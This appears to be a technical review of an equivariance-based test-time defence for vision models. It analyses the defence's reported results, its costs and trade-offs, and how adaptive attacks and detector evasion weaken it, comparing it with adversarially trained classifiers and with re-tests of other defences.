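*Robust Perception through Equivariance* tests the equivariance repair on six models, four with ordinary training and two with adversarial training. Every attack could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the standard attacks, the attacked images did not depend on the repair method. To save computation, the researchers shrank Cityscapes images from 2,048 by 1,024 pixels to 680 by 340 and used a random 2% of ImageNet. Shrinking makes segmentation harder even without an attack, because a pedestrian 30 pixels tall becomes 10 pixels tall.

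### Ordinary models under standard attacks

The table compares the repair methods on PGD-attacked images. The last column gives the unrepaired model's score on clean images.

| Task | No repair | Rotation | Contrastive | Invariance | Equivariance | Clean images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cityscapes (mIoU) | 1.31 | 13.20 | 8.44 | 14.49 | 30.76 | 58.29 |
| PASCAL VOC (mIoU) | 6.46 | 6.91 | 18.72 | 39.07 | 43.51 | 69.52 |
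| COCO (mIoU) | 2.62 | 5.79 | 14.75 | 23.92 | 24.51 | 63.02 |
| COCO instances (mask AP) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 12.9 | 21.3 | 34.5 |

The last row uses the measure for instance segmentation, mask average precision (AP), which counts a predicted outline as correct if its intersection over union with a real object's outline reaches a set threshold. Suppose an image shows two people and the model outputs three outlines, of which the most and least confident are correct. Finding the first person takes one outline, so the precision is 1. Finding both takes three outlines, one of them wrong, so the precision is 2/3. Averaging the two precisions gives an AP of about 0.83, or 83 on the scale in the table. The usual COCO measure averages AP over ten thresholds and all classes.

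The equivariance repair did best on all four tasks, but its lead over the invariance baseline varied from 16.27 points on Cityscapes to 0.59 on COCO segmentation. The paper gives no margins of error, and the repair adds random noise, so the 0.59-point lead could be due to chance. Comparing features position by position apparently made little difference on that task. The dataset alone can't explain the small lead, because the lead was 8.4 points for instance segmentation on COCO. The model or the repair settings may matter more.

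The momentum iterative method (MIM) is a version of PGD in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. Repaired scores under MIM were within about 3 points of those under PGD. Before repair, Houdini did the most damage to the three segmentation models, reducing their scores to 0.05 mIoU or less. After the equivariance repair, the models scored 30.52 on Cityscapes, 52.26 on PASCAL VOC and 37.33 on COCO. The repaired scores on PASCAL VOC and COCO were much higher than those under PGD.

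This is likely because Houdini's loss has almost no gradient at pixels that are already wrong by a clear margin, whereas PGD on the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing them further from the decision boundary. Houdini can therefore mislabel nearly every pixel but leave many close to the boundary, where a small repair can move them back. An attack's effect on the unrepaired model is a poor guide to how much damage remains after repair.

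### Targeted attacks

The researchers also attacked the ordinary Cityscapes model to make it output a false map they had chosen. They could then measure how closely its output matched that map and how closely it matched the correct one.

| Attack | Compared with | No repair | Invariance | Equivariance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | Attacker's map | 68.03 | 12.92 | 14.96 |
| PGD | Correct map | 10.08 | 25.10 | 30.01 |
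| Houdini | Attacker's map | 54.49 | 12.83 | 16.80 |
| Houdini | Correct map | 17.17 | 24.56 | 30.26 |

Both repairs removed most of the output's match with the attacker's map. The invariance repair moved the output slightly further from that map but recovered less of the correct one. A low match with the attacker's map therefore means that the attacker failed, but the model may still have labelled the scene incorrectly.

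The equivariance repair brought the Cityscapes model to between 28.5 and 30.8 mIoU whether the attack was PGD, MIM or Houdini, targeted or untargeted. These similar results suggest that much of the limit on recovery comes from the repair itself rather than the particular attack.

### Adversarially trained models

Repair helps much less when the model already resists attacks. On the ImageNet classifier, which came from Wong, Rice and Kolter's 2020 work on fast adversarial training, equivariance repair raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 32.2%. Contrastive repair raised it to 29.3%, invariance to 28.6% and rotation prediction to 28.2%. Adding random noise to the image, which needs no optimisation, raised it to 28.0%, about a quarter of the gain from equivariance repair.

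If the 2% sample came from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, it contained 1,000 images, and the repair corrected 57 more predictions than it made wrong. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points, but differences between methods are more reliable because the methods were tested on the same images.

Invariance and equivariance both reached 32.2% accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack. For invariance, that is 3.6 points higher than against PGD, whereas no other method's accuracy differed by more than half a point between the two attacks. The 32.2% for invariance could be a copying error.

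On the adversarially trained Cityscapes model, equivariance repair raised mIoU from 26.61 to 29.65 under PGD and from 23.47 to 29.80 under Houdini. Contrastive repair came closest under PGD, at 28.14.

Under PGD, the ordinary Cityscapes model with repair scored 30.76 mIoU, slightly higher than the adversarially trained model. But repair is not a substitute for adversarial training, because an attacker who accounts for repair reduces the ordinary model's score to 11.64. The adversarially trained model also scores much higher on clean images, with 53.23 before repair and 48.74 after it, compared with 37.95 for the repaired ordinary model.

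### Lower accuracy on clean images

A system that repairs every image also changes clean ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many images are attacked. Let G be the number of points that repair gains on an attacked image, L the number it loses on a clean one, and p the share of attacked images. Repair gains pG and loses (1 − p)L on average, so it breaks even at

p = L/(L + G).

The table applies this to the equivariance repair and PGD. The segmentation results are approximate because mIoU is not a simple average over images.

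| Model | Clean, no repair | Clean, repaired | Attacked, repaired | Break-even share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cityscapes | 58.29 | 37.95 | 30.76 | 41% |
| PASCAL VOC | 69.52 | 56.58 | 43.51 | 26% |
| COCO | 63.02 | 44.71 | 24.51 | 46% |
| COCO instances | 34.5 | 23.4 | 21.3 | 34% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 51.5 | 49.3 | 32.2 | 28% |
| Cityscapes, adversarially trained | 53.23 | 48.74 | 29.65 | 60% |

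Few systems would face attacks on a quarter or more of their images. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but an operator who fears a rare, disastrous attack might accept worse results on ordinary images. Still, a 20-point loss on ordinary street scenes would be hard to justify in a car, because those errors could also cause accidents.

The clean scores also help explain why repair recovers so little on some tasks. On Cityscapes, attacked images score 27.53 points lower after repair than clean images do without it, and repair alone lowers the score of clean images by 20.34 points. In instance segmentation, repair accounts for 11.1 of the 13.2 missing points. On COCO segmentation, it accounts for less than half.

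On PASCAL VOC, the invariance baseline scored 63.64 mIoU on clean images after repair, 7.06 points more than equivariance, but 4.44 points less than equivariance under PGD. Equivariance therefore has the higher average score only if more than 61% of images are attacked. Contrastive repair scored 66.92 on clean images but only 18.72 under PGD. Rotation prediction did badly on both, with 28.63 on clean images and 6.91 under attack.

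### Choosing the repair bound

A smaller repair bound v limits the damage to clean images but also makes it harder to undo an attack. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* measures this trade-off on the adversarially trained Cityscapes model. The scores on attacked images were measured with an attack that takes the repair into account.

| Repair bound v, in levels | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU |
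|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 53.23 | 26.61 |
| 1 | 53.24 | 27.03 |
| 2 | 53.09 | 27.57 |
| 4 | 52.38 | 28.53 |
| 6 | 50.62 | 29.22 |
| 8 | 48.84 | 29.57 |
| 10 | 48.74 | 29.83 |

The paper calls a bound of 1 a "sweet spot" because it adds 0.4 points under attack with no loss on clean images. A bound of 4, equal to the attack bound, also looks like a reasonable choice. It gives 60% of the largest gain under attack with 19% of the largest loss on clean images. Raising the bound from 4 to 10 adds only 1.30 points under attack and loses another 3.64 on clean images.

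These results do not hold for ordinary models. At a bound of 6, the adversarially trained model lost 2.61 points on clean images, while the ordinary Cityscapes model lost 20.34. The repair is a small, optimised change to the image, and ordinary networks react strongly to such changes. The paper has no comparable table for ordinary models, where a well-chosen bound would help most.

### Time and memory

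The researchers measured time and memory for COCO segmentation on an A6000, a workstation graphics processor.

| Method | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No repair | 0.016 | 0.391 |
| Rotation | 0.322 | 3.102 |
| Contrastive | 0.152 | 0.731 |
| Invariance | 1.632 | 10.049 |
| Equivariance | 1.653 | 10.357 |

The equivariance repair takes 1.653 seconds, about 100 times as long as the 0.016 seconds needed to run the model once. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 23 metres in the longer time and 22 centimetres in the shorter. The paper's appendix gives different timings, 1.699 seconds with repair and 0.046 without, a ratio of about 37. The two repair times nearly agree, so the ratios differ mainly because the times for the unrepaired model differ.

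The full 20-round repair may be slower still. Detection, which computes the consistency score once, takes 0.169 seconds. Computing the score 20 times would take 3.4 seconds even without gradients, about twice the reported repair time. If computing gradients takes about twice as long as running the model forwards, the timed repair had only two or three rounds, which fits the setting of two that the paper appears to give for COCO. At that rate, 20 rounds would take at least ten seconds.

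The repair needs so much memory because computing gradients requires the intermediate results from the image and all eight transformed copies. The researchers chose eight transformations because that number fits on a 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, when it processes one image at a time. Memory use grows roughly with the number of pixels, and a full-size Cityscapes image has 13 times as many as the 400 by 400 images in this test, so repairing one could take over 100 GB. Processing one transformed copy at a time and adding up the gradients could use much less memory, since the score is a sum over copies. This would take longer because it means processing the original image again for each copy.

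### Repairing only suspicious images

One way to reduce these drawbacks is to compute the consistency score first and repair only images whose score falls below a threshold. The table shows the effect on clean images.

| Task | No repair | Repair every image | Detect first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cityscapes | 58.29 | 37.95 | 51.13 |
| PASCAL VOC | 69.52 | 56.58 | 63.05 |
| COCO | 63.02 | 44.71 | 58.71 |
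| COCO instances | 34.5 | 23.4 | 34.5 |

Detecting first restored all of the lost performance for instance segmentation, and about three quarters of it on COCO, two thirds on Cityscapes and half on PASCAL VOC. The remaining losses suggest many false alarms. If repair harms flagged and unflagged images equally, the detector flagged about a quarter of clean COCO images, a third of clean Cityscapes images and half of clean PASCAL VOC images. The true rates could be lower if repair harms flagged images more. The paper reports neither the thresholds nor the false-alarm rates.

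False alarms also reduce the time saved by repairing only flagged images. An unflagged COCO image takes up to 0.185 seconds, which covers detection and one run of the model. If the detector flags a quarter of clean images, the average rises to about 0.6 seconds. That is much faster than repairing every image, but it still takes nearly 40 times as long as running the model alone.

The paper states that running detection before repair causes no "significant reduction in defense performance", but it reports scores only for clean images. Any attack the detector misses goes unrepaired. If it missed 10% of PGD attacks on the ordinary Cityscapes model, the average score under attack would fall from 30.76 to about 27.8, assuming the missed images score 1.31, the average without repair.

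ImageNet is missing from this comparison. Detecting first would probably not work there, given the nearly equal average scores of clean and attacked images.

### How current robust classifiers compare

Adversarially trained classifiers have improved considerably since the repair experiments. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list the accuracy of four strong ones on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, with the same bound of 4 levels. The table shows two of them beside the repaired classifier.

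| Classifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 classifier, no repair | 51.5% | 26.5% | not reported |
| 2020 classifier, equivariance repair | 49.3% | 32.2% | not reported |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Swin-L, a transformer with 196.5 million parameters, is about 30 points more accurate than the repaired classifier both on clean images and under PGD. The much smaller ResNet-101 also beats the repaired classifier by more than 14 points under PGD. Swin-L and ResNet-101 each run once per image, with no repair.

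The samples differ, and the details of PGD may too, but neither difference is likely to explain gaps this large. The newer tests ran PGD for 100 steps. Tests usually use more images than either sample. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust models, measures clean accuracy on 50,000 images and accuracy under AutoAttack on 5,000. Its weakest adversarially trained classifier, the early VGG13 architecture, reached 49.14% clean and 23.08% under AutoAttack, so the classifier in the repair experiments started near the low end of what adversarial training can achieve.

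RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, normally excludes defences that run an optimisation at inference time, because they often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much real robustness. Its 30 ImageNet classifiers average 73.12% accuracy on clean images and 46.69% under AutoAttack, according to Bunzel, and the best reaches 78.80% and 62.12%. The newest model dates from 2024, so the ranking may not include the strongest current ones.

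For the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues list, accuracy was only 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, but the difference can be far larger for other defences. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, it gave lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 defences, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. The repaired classifier's 32.2% accuracy under PGD therefore can't substitute for an AutoAttack result.

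Repair could in principle be added to Swin-L. The experiments do not show whether it would still help a classifier that already has over 60% accuracy under attack, or whether changing the image would lose more accuracy than it recovers.

### How current robust segmentation models compare

The comparison is less clear for segmentation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained UPerNet with a small ConvNeXt network scores 75.20 mIoU on clean images and 34.6 under the Segmentation Ensemble Attack, a set of attacks with 100 iterations. *TsallisPGD* (2026) gives the same clean score for this model on PASCAL VOC. The repaired PASCAL VOC model scores 56.58 on clean images and 43.51 under PGD.

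The repaired model's higher score under attack is misleading because PGD in the repair experiments targeted only the model. When the attacker also accounts for the repair step, the score drops to 25.68. An adversarially trained model has no separate repair step, so an attack on the model tests the whole defence. The networks and possibly the attack bounds also differ, so 25.68 is only roughly comparable with the adversarially trained model's 34.6. The 18.6-point gap on clean images does not depend on the attack, though part of it may come from the different networks.

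Attacks on segmentation models have also become stronger since the repair experiments, which tested repair against PGD, MIM and Houdini. *TsallisPGD* reports a 300-iteration attack that ranked best on average across 21 combinations of models and perturbation sizes. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) generates training images with an attack that brings a model below 3% mIoU on PASCAL VOC within ten iterations. The earlier results may therefore overstate how well repair would work today, even against an attacker who does not know about it.

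## Testing the repair against attackers who know about it

The accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed. The repair makes this limit especially hard to tighten, since the attacker has to anticipate how 20 steps of optimisation will change the image.

### Gradients through a repair

To run PGD against the whole defence, the attacker needs to know how a small change to the submitted image affects the loss after repair. Computing this gradient means multiplying together one derivative for each repair step. If every step halves or doubles the gradient, it becomes about a million times smaller or larger after 20 steps.

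The equivariance repair adds another difficulty because each step uses only the sign of a gradient. A tiny change to the submitted image usually leaves every sign unchanged, so the repair makes the same moves and the repaired image shifts by the same tiny change. The exact derivative of the repair is therefore what it would be if the repair did nothing. The attacker's changes alter the repair's moves only when a sign flips, and the derivative does not capture those jumps.

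The two-pixel model F(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ illustrates the problem. With small steps and a large enough repair bound, the repair sets both pixels to their average, so the output after repair is x₁ + x₂. The attacker should lower both pixels. But the gradient computed without the repair is (3, −1), so PGD lowers the first pixel and raises the second by the same amount, which leaves the repaired output unchanged.

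Suppose each pixel may change by up to 1.1. PGD turns the clean image (1, 1) into (−0.1, 2.1), the repair returns it to (1, 1), and the defence appears to work. Lowering both pixels by 1.1 instead produces (−0.1, −0.1). The model's output for this image is −0.2, which is wrong, and the repair does not change the image because its pixels are already equal.

### Adding consistency to the attacker's objective

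*Robust Perception through Equivariance* includes two adaptive attacks. The first avoids differentiating through the repair. It rewards the attacker for keeping the image consistent, so that the repair has less to correct:

maximise L(x + δ) + λ · S(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where L is the classification or segmentation loss, S is the consistency score and λ sets how much consistency counts. The paper argues that this puts the attacker in a "lose-lose situation". An attacker who ignores the repair produces an inconsistent image that the repair can correct, while one who accounts for it spends part of the perturbation on consistency and does less damage.

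In the two-pixel example, an attack that keeps the views consistent must change each pixel by more than 1, compared with just over 0.5 for one that ignores the repair. An attacker limited to 0.6 per pixel can't make a change that large, but one limited to 1.1 can. The argument therefore depends on the attacker's limit being only a little above what an attack that ignores the repair needs.

An attacker who knows about the repair may be able to fool an ordinary segmentation network and still keep its predictions somewhat consistent under spatial transformations. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) reduced an ordinary PASCAL VOC network from 77.2 mIoU to 0.6 by changing each pixel value by at most one level. The repair experiments allowed four levels, which may leave room to satisfy the consistency check as well.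 The comparison is rough because the experiments used different networks.

This form of attack comes from the earlier work on contrastive repair. Mao and colleagues varied the weight from 0 to 10 on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Larger weights reduced the benefit of the repair until the repaired classifier did worse than the unrepaired one. But larger weights also weakened the attack on the classifier, and accuracy was lowest at a weight of 0. They concluded that ordinary PGD was the best attack and used only that in their remaining experiments.

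*Robust Perception through Equivariance* reports results for this adaptive attack on three models, each tested without a defence and with five different defences. Sixteen of the 18 results are identical to those for PGD. On the ordinary Cityscapes model, the paper found that a weight of 0 made the attack strongest against every defence except the equivariance repair, so the "adaptive" results for those defences are PGD results. Against the equivariance repair, the strongest weight was 1,000, which lowered the score from 30.76 to 30.28 mIoU. On the adversarially trained Cityscapes model, the repair's score fell from 29.65 to 29.63 mIoU.

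These small drops are weak support for the "lose-lose" argument. The paper does not report how the unrepaired Cityscapes model scored on the images made with a weight of 1,000, since that entry repeats the PGD result, so readers cannot tell how much damage the attacker gave up for consistency. The attack is also optimised to raise consistency before the repair, but the attacker needs the answer to be wrong after the repair. Those goals can differ because the repair keeps changing images that are already as consistent as clean ones.

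### Attacking the repaired image

The second adaptive attack aims at the output after repair. It uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018 for defences with unusable gradients. Each step works as follows:

1. Run the full repair on the current attacked image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the repaired image.
3. Apply that gradient to the attacked image, as if the repair had changed nothing, and return any pixel outside the attack bound to its limit.

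The attack therefore takes the repair's output into account, even though it uses a crude substitute for the repair's derivative. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* ran ten attack steps, each containing a 20-step repair, for 200 repair steps in total. The last column below shows how much of the repair's gain under PGD remained under BPDA.

| Model | No repair, PGD | Repair, PGD | Repair, BPDA | Gain remaining |
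|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cityscapes (mIoU) | 1.31 | 30.76 | 11.64 | 35% |
| PASCAL VOC (mIoU) | 6.46 | 43.51 | 25.68 | 52% |
| COCO (mIoU) | 2.62 | 24.51 | 18.69 | 73% |
| COCO instances (mask AP) | 0.0 | 21.3 | 9.9 | 46% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 26.5% | 32.2% | 30.4% | 68% |
| Cityscapes, adversarially trained (mIoU) | 26.61 | 29.65 | 29.83 | 106% |

On the ordinary Cityscapes model, ten attack steps removed almost two thirds of the gain from repair. A targeted version of the attack also raised the repaired output's match with the attacker's false map from 14.96 to 25.82 mIoU and lowered its match with the correct map from 30.01 to 20.14.

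On the adversarially trained Cityscapes model, the adaptive attack did slightly less damage than PGD, which suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. An attacker who knows about the repair can always use PGD instead, so an adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. The lowest score for this repaired model is 29.56 mIoU, under MIM, and choosing the most damaging attack for each image separately could lower it further.

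Still, the same attack lowered the invariance repair's score on the adversarially trained Cityscapes model from 27.74 to 23.31 mIoU, below the 26.61 of the model without repair. The paper concludes that the invariance repair had mostly relied on obfuscated gradients, which mislead an attack without making the model more robust. The attack can therefore find a serious weakness, which counts modestly in favour of the equivariance repair, though that repair could have a similar weakness that ten steps were too few to find.

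On ImageNet, the repair kept a 3.9-percentage-point advantage. Adding random noise to the image kept a 1.5-point advantage, with 28.0% accuracy under both PGD and BPDA. Averaging gradients over many noise samples might remove some of that advantage, and the equivariance repair also contains random noise.

### Nine earlier defences under stronger attacks

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-tested nine classifier defences that do extra computation for each image. It divides them into input purification, which changes the image, and model adaptation, which changes the network's weights or internal activations. All nine use an iterative algorithm, seven need an auxiliary network, three use randomness and one draws on other images. The equivariance repair is an input purification method that is iterative and uses randomness but needs no auxiliary network.

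The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, except in the row for activation correction, where the limit was 2. The time is relative to running the underlying classifier alone.

| Defence | Originally reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Label-consistency repair | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
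| Contrastive repair | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Denoising with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Repair guided by an attack detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| One-step repair guided by a discriminator | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Lowering confidence in the first prediction | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raising confidence in the first prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
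| Correcting activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Extra layer based on a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |

The 34.5% for correcting activations comes from the re-test's own reproduction of the original attack. The defence's developers had reported about 50%.

None of the five defences built on a robust classifier did better than that classifier alone, and four did worse. The other four defences improved on their classifiers, but those had almost no robustness to begin with. Denoising gained the most, reaching 33.7%, which is still well below what a good adversarially trained classifier achieves in a single run. Whether the underlying classifier is already robust also matters for judging the equivariance repair, because its largest gains are on ordinary models.

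Accuracy fell the most for the label-consistency repair. Shi and colleagues had obtained 51.02% on images made by a single FGSM step against the undefended classifier. The re-test used BPDA against the defence itself, with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It averaged the gradients over all the repair's intermediate images to push the whole sequence towards a wrong class. After 1,000 iterations, accuracy was 3.7%. The re-test did not cover Shi and colleagues' other variant, repair by rotation prediction.

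The original evaluation of the denoising defence used BPDA, even though the defence's steps could be differentiated directly. The re-test used exact gradients averaged over 200 random runs, and accuracy fell from 69.71% to 33.7% after only ten attack steps. Because the re-test changed both the type of gradient and the number of runs averaged, the drop can't be attributed to replacing BPDA alone. But it does show that accuracy under a BPDA attack can greatly overstate a defence's robustness.

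### The dispute over contrastive repair

The original figures for the contrastive repair came from attacks on the undefended classifier. Accuracy was 67.79% under AutoAttack and 63.83% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, although AutoAttack is usually the stronger test. AutoAttack appeared weaker because its software returns the original image by default when the attack fails to fool the classifier or the classifier is already wrong. Most of the "attacked" images that reached the repair were therefore clean.

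*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* instead kept the most damaging perturbation for every image, even if it had not fooled the classifier. Accuracy after repair was 63.9%, compared with 59.4% for the classifier alone under the same attack, so the repair still appeared to help. When the attack targeted the whole defence, using BPDA and averaging gradients over 16 random runs, accuracy fell to 58.4%. With the repair's random choices fixed, it was 56.4%. Ordinary PGD was evidently not the best attack on this repair, contrary to what Mao and colleagues had concluded.

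*Robust Perception through Equivariance* replies that the re-test weakened the repair by processing images in batches of 50. The paper uses batches of 400 and calls this the original setting, but the re-test gives the original size as 512. The contrastive loss compares the suspect image with others in its batch, so a larger batch could guide the repair better. With batches of 400, the contrastive repair scored 28.8% on ImageNet under BPDA, compared with 26.5% without repair.

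This reply leaves much of the criticism unanswered. The re-test used batches of 50 and still measured 67.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the original 67.79%, so the smaller batch did not noticeably weaken the repair against that attack. The reply also relies on a different dataset and classifier, and the paper does not describe averaging the gradients over random runs. On the same ImageNet test, adding random noise gave 28.0%, only 0.8 points less than the contrastive repair. Repeating the CIFAR-10 attack with the larger batch would answer the criticism more directly.

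### Judging the equivariance repair by the same standard

The equivariance repair appeared after this re-test, and its own developers ran the adaptive tests above. The table compares those tests with the recommendations in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*.

| Recommendation | Tests of the equivariance repair |
|---|---|
| Transfer attacks from the undefended model and from other models | Several attacks from the undefended model, none reported from others |
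| Try black-box attacks | None reported |
| Attack the whole defence with several losses and restarts | None reported |
| Try several substitutes for the repair's gradient | One substitute, which ignores the repair |
| Average over random choices, or fix them | Neither described |
| Check that adaptive attacks beat standard ones | BPDA did so on five of six models |

Transferred attacks have been tested the most, since the standard PGD, MIM and Houdini attacks were all transferred. Black-box attacks would add a different kind of evidence because they need no gradients. Decision-based attacks, a type of black-box attack, use only the predicted labels, so misleading gradients cannot stop them. Under one such attack, raising confidence in the first prediction did not make a classifier more robust.

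The repair uses random noise, so two repairs of the same image can end differently, and a BPDA gradient from a single run may reflect the noise as much as the attack. The re-test therefore averages over 16 runs, which is a form of EOT.

The paper reports only the result of a ten-step attack. Ten steps may be enough if the gradients are accurate, as they were for the denoising defence, but an attack that uses a poor substitute for the gradient is more likely to progress slowly. A standard check is to raise the number of steps until the accuracy stops falling.

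Thorough tests take a long time. At about 1.65 seconds per repair on COCO, ten BPDA steps take about 17 seconds per image. A thousand steps with 16 random runs per step would take over seven hours per image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* suggests that a defense's heavy computation could become an advantage if it forced the attacker to use even more.

However, the attacker may not have to run the full repair at every step of the attack. For the defence that lowers confidence in the first prediction, the re-test used an attack prepared on a five-step version against the full 20-step version. On one classifier, this lowered accuracy to 61.1%, compared with 65.9% for an attack prepared without the defence. An attacker might similarly prepare an image against a shortened equivariance repair with fewer transformations. The attacker also has to prepare the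 image only once, while the defender has to repair every suspicious image as it arrives.

The 11.64 mIoU on Cityscapes is still an unreliable measure of the repair's robustness, because a better attack can only lower it. The gains on the two adversarially trained models are both below 4 points, so a better attack could more easily erase them.

### Stronger attacks on segmentation models

The attacker's choice of loss also affects the result. A segmentation attack has to change the labels of 100,000 or more pixels at once, but with cross-entropy loss, much of the gradient comes from pixels that are already misclassified. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the size of the gradient with respect to the logits, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls.

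With two classes, for example, a pixel contributes a gradient of length 0.57 when the correct class has a probability of 0.6, and 1.40 when that probability has fallen to 0.01. A pixel that is already misclassified therefore has about 2.5 times as much influence on the attacker's next step as one that is still classified correctly.

They propose three losses that avoid this. The first is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose gradient fades to zero as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. The second is the cross-entropy without misclassified pixels. The third also leaves those pixels out but gives pixels of rare classes more weight, because mIoU counts every class equally. SEA, the ensemble attack used as a benchmark in the previous section, combines the three.

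SEA's advantage over earlier attacks depends on the size of the perturbation. On an adversarially trained PASCAL VOC model with a bound of 12 levels, SegPGD, an earlier attack designed for segmentation, reduced the score to 15.8 mIoU, and SEA reduced it to 5.5. At 4 levels, the bound in the repair experiments, the scores were almost identical, at 64.8 and 64.9. On two adversarially trained models for ADE20K, SEA lowered the score at 4 levels by a further 1.8 and 2.6 points. Those differences would matter for a repair that adds about 3 points, although a stronger attack would also lower the score without repair.

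Running SEA on the undefended model and then repairing the images could make the repair look more effective than it is. SEA's losses, like Houdini's, largely stop pushing a pixel's prediction once its label is clearly wrong, so a small repair may restore the correct label at many pixels. A better test would compute SEA's losses on the repaired image at every step, so that the attack would again target any pixel whose label the repair had corrected.

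Croce and colleagues also discuss segmentation defences that remove noise from an image before the model processes it. Researchers had tested these defences only against attacks with limited budgets, although stronger attacks had already defeated similar defences for classifiers. The BPDA test of the equivariance repair is more demanding because it targets the repaired image, but it was limited to ten steps, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

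### Evaluations since 2024

Defences that combine several predictions continue to look stronger in their first evaluations than in later ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a defence that had done well against AutoAttack. An unrestricted attack on it could turn a blank image into something with recognisable features of the target class, which suggested that the defence's gradients were informative. A stronger adaptive attack nevertheless reduced its accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Gradients that are useful for making large changes to an image can still be misleading when an attack is limited to small ones.

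*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents SAFER, a method that uses randomly altered copies of each image to adapt a model during use. The main tests use perturbations transferred from an independent model, and the paper claims robustness only in that setting. It also tests an EOT attack that averages gradients over SAFER's random views, but describes a fully adaptive attacker as an open challenge for this kind of defence.

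### Why detecting first weakens the defence

Repairing only suspicious images reduces the loss of accuracy on clean ones, but it also gives the attacker another way to succeed. The system uses the original prediction whenever the consistency score reaches a threshold τ, so it never repairs an attacked image that fools the model and passes the detector.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the detector accepts differences of up to 0.5 between the pixels, because clean images such as (1, 0.5) differ by that much. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.8 can turn the clean image (1, 1) into (0.2, 0.7). The detector accepts this image, so the repair never runs, and the model outputs 3 × 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1, which is wrong. The repair would have set both pixels to 0.45 and restored a correct output of 0.9.

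When every image is repaired, an attacker needs a change of just over 1 per pixel to succeed. Repairing only the images that the detector flags lowers this to just over 0.75. The more variation the detector tolerates to avoid false alarms on clean images, the less protection remains.

Attacking the detector is also easier than attacking the repair. A suitable objective is

maximise L(x + δ) − λ · max(0, τ − S(x + δ)).

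The second term penalises the image only while its score is below the threshold. Once the image passes, the attacker can use the rest of the perturbation to cause the wrong prediction. Unlike the repair, the score involves no inner optimisation, so ordinary PGD can use its exact gradient. Computing the score also takes about a tenth as long as a repair.

*Robust Perception through Equivariance* proposes detecting attacked images before repairing them, but it does not test an attack designed to evade the detection threshold. Its consistency-weighted attack is similar, but the paper does not report the consistency scores of the resulting images or how many would have passed the detector.

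The attacker can also trigger the repair on purpose. *ATAC* (2025), a defence for CLIP, applies a correction only when a measure based on altered copies of the image reaches a threshold. The paper tests this defence against an attack that raises the measure to trigger the correction and uses EOT to make the final answer wrong. A full evaluation of a defence that detects attacks before repairing them would need both an attack that gets past the detector and one that makes the repair fail.
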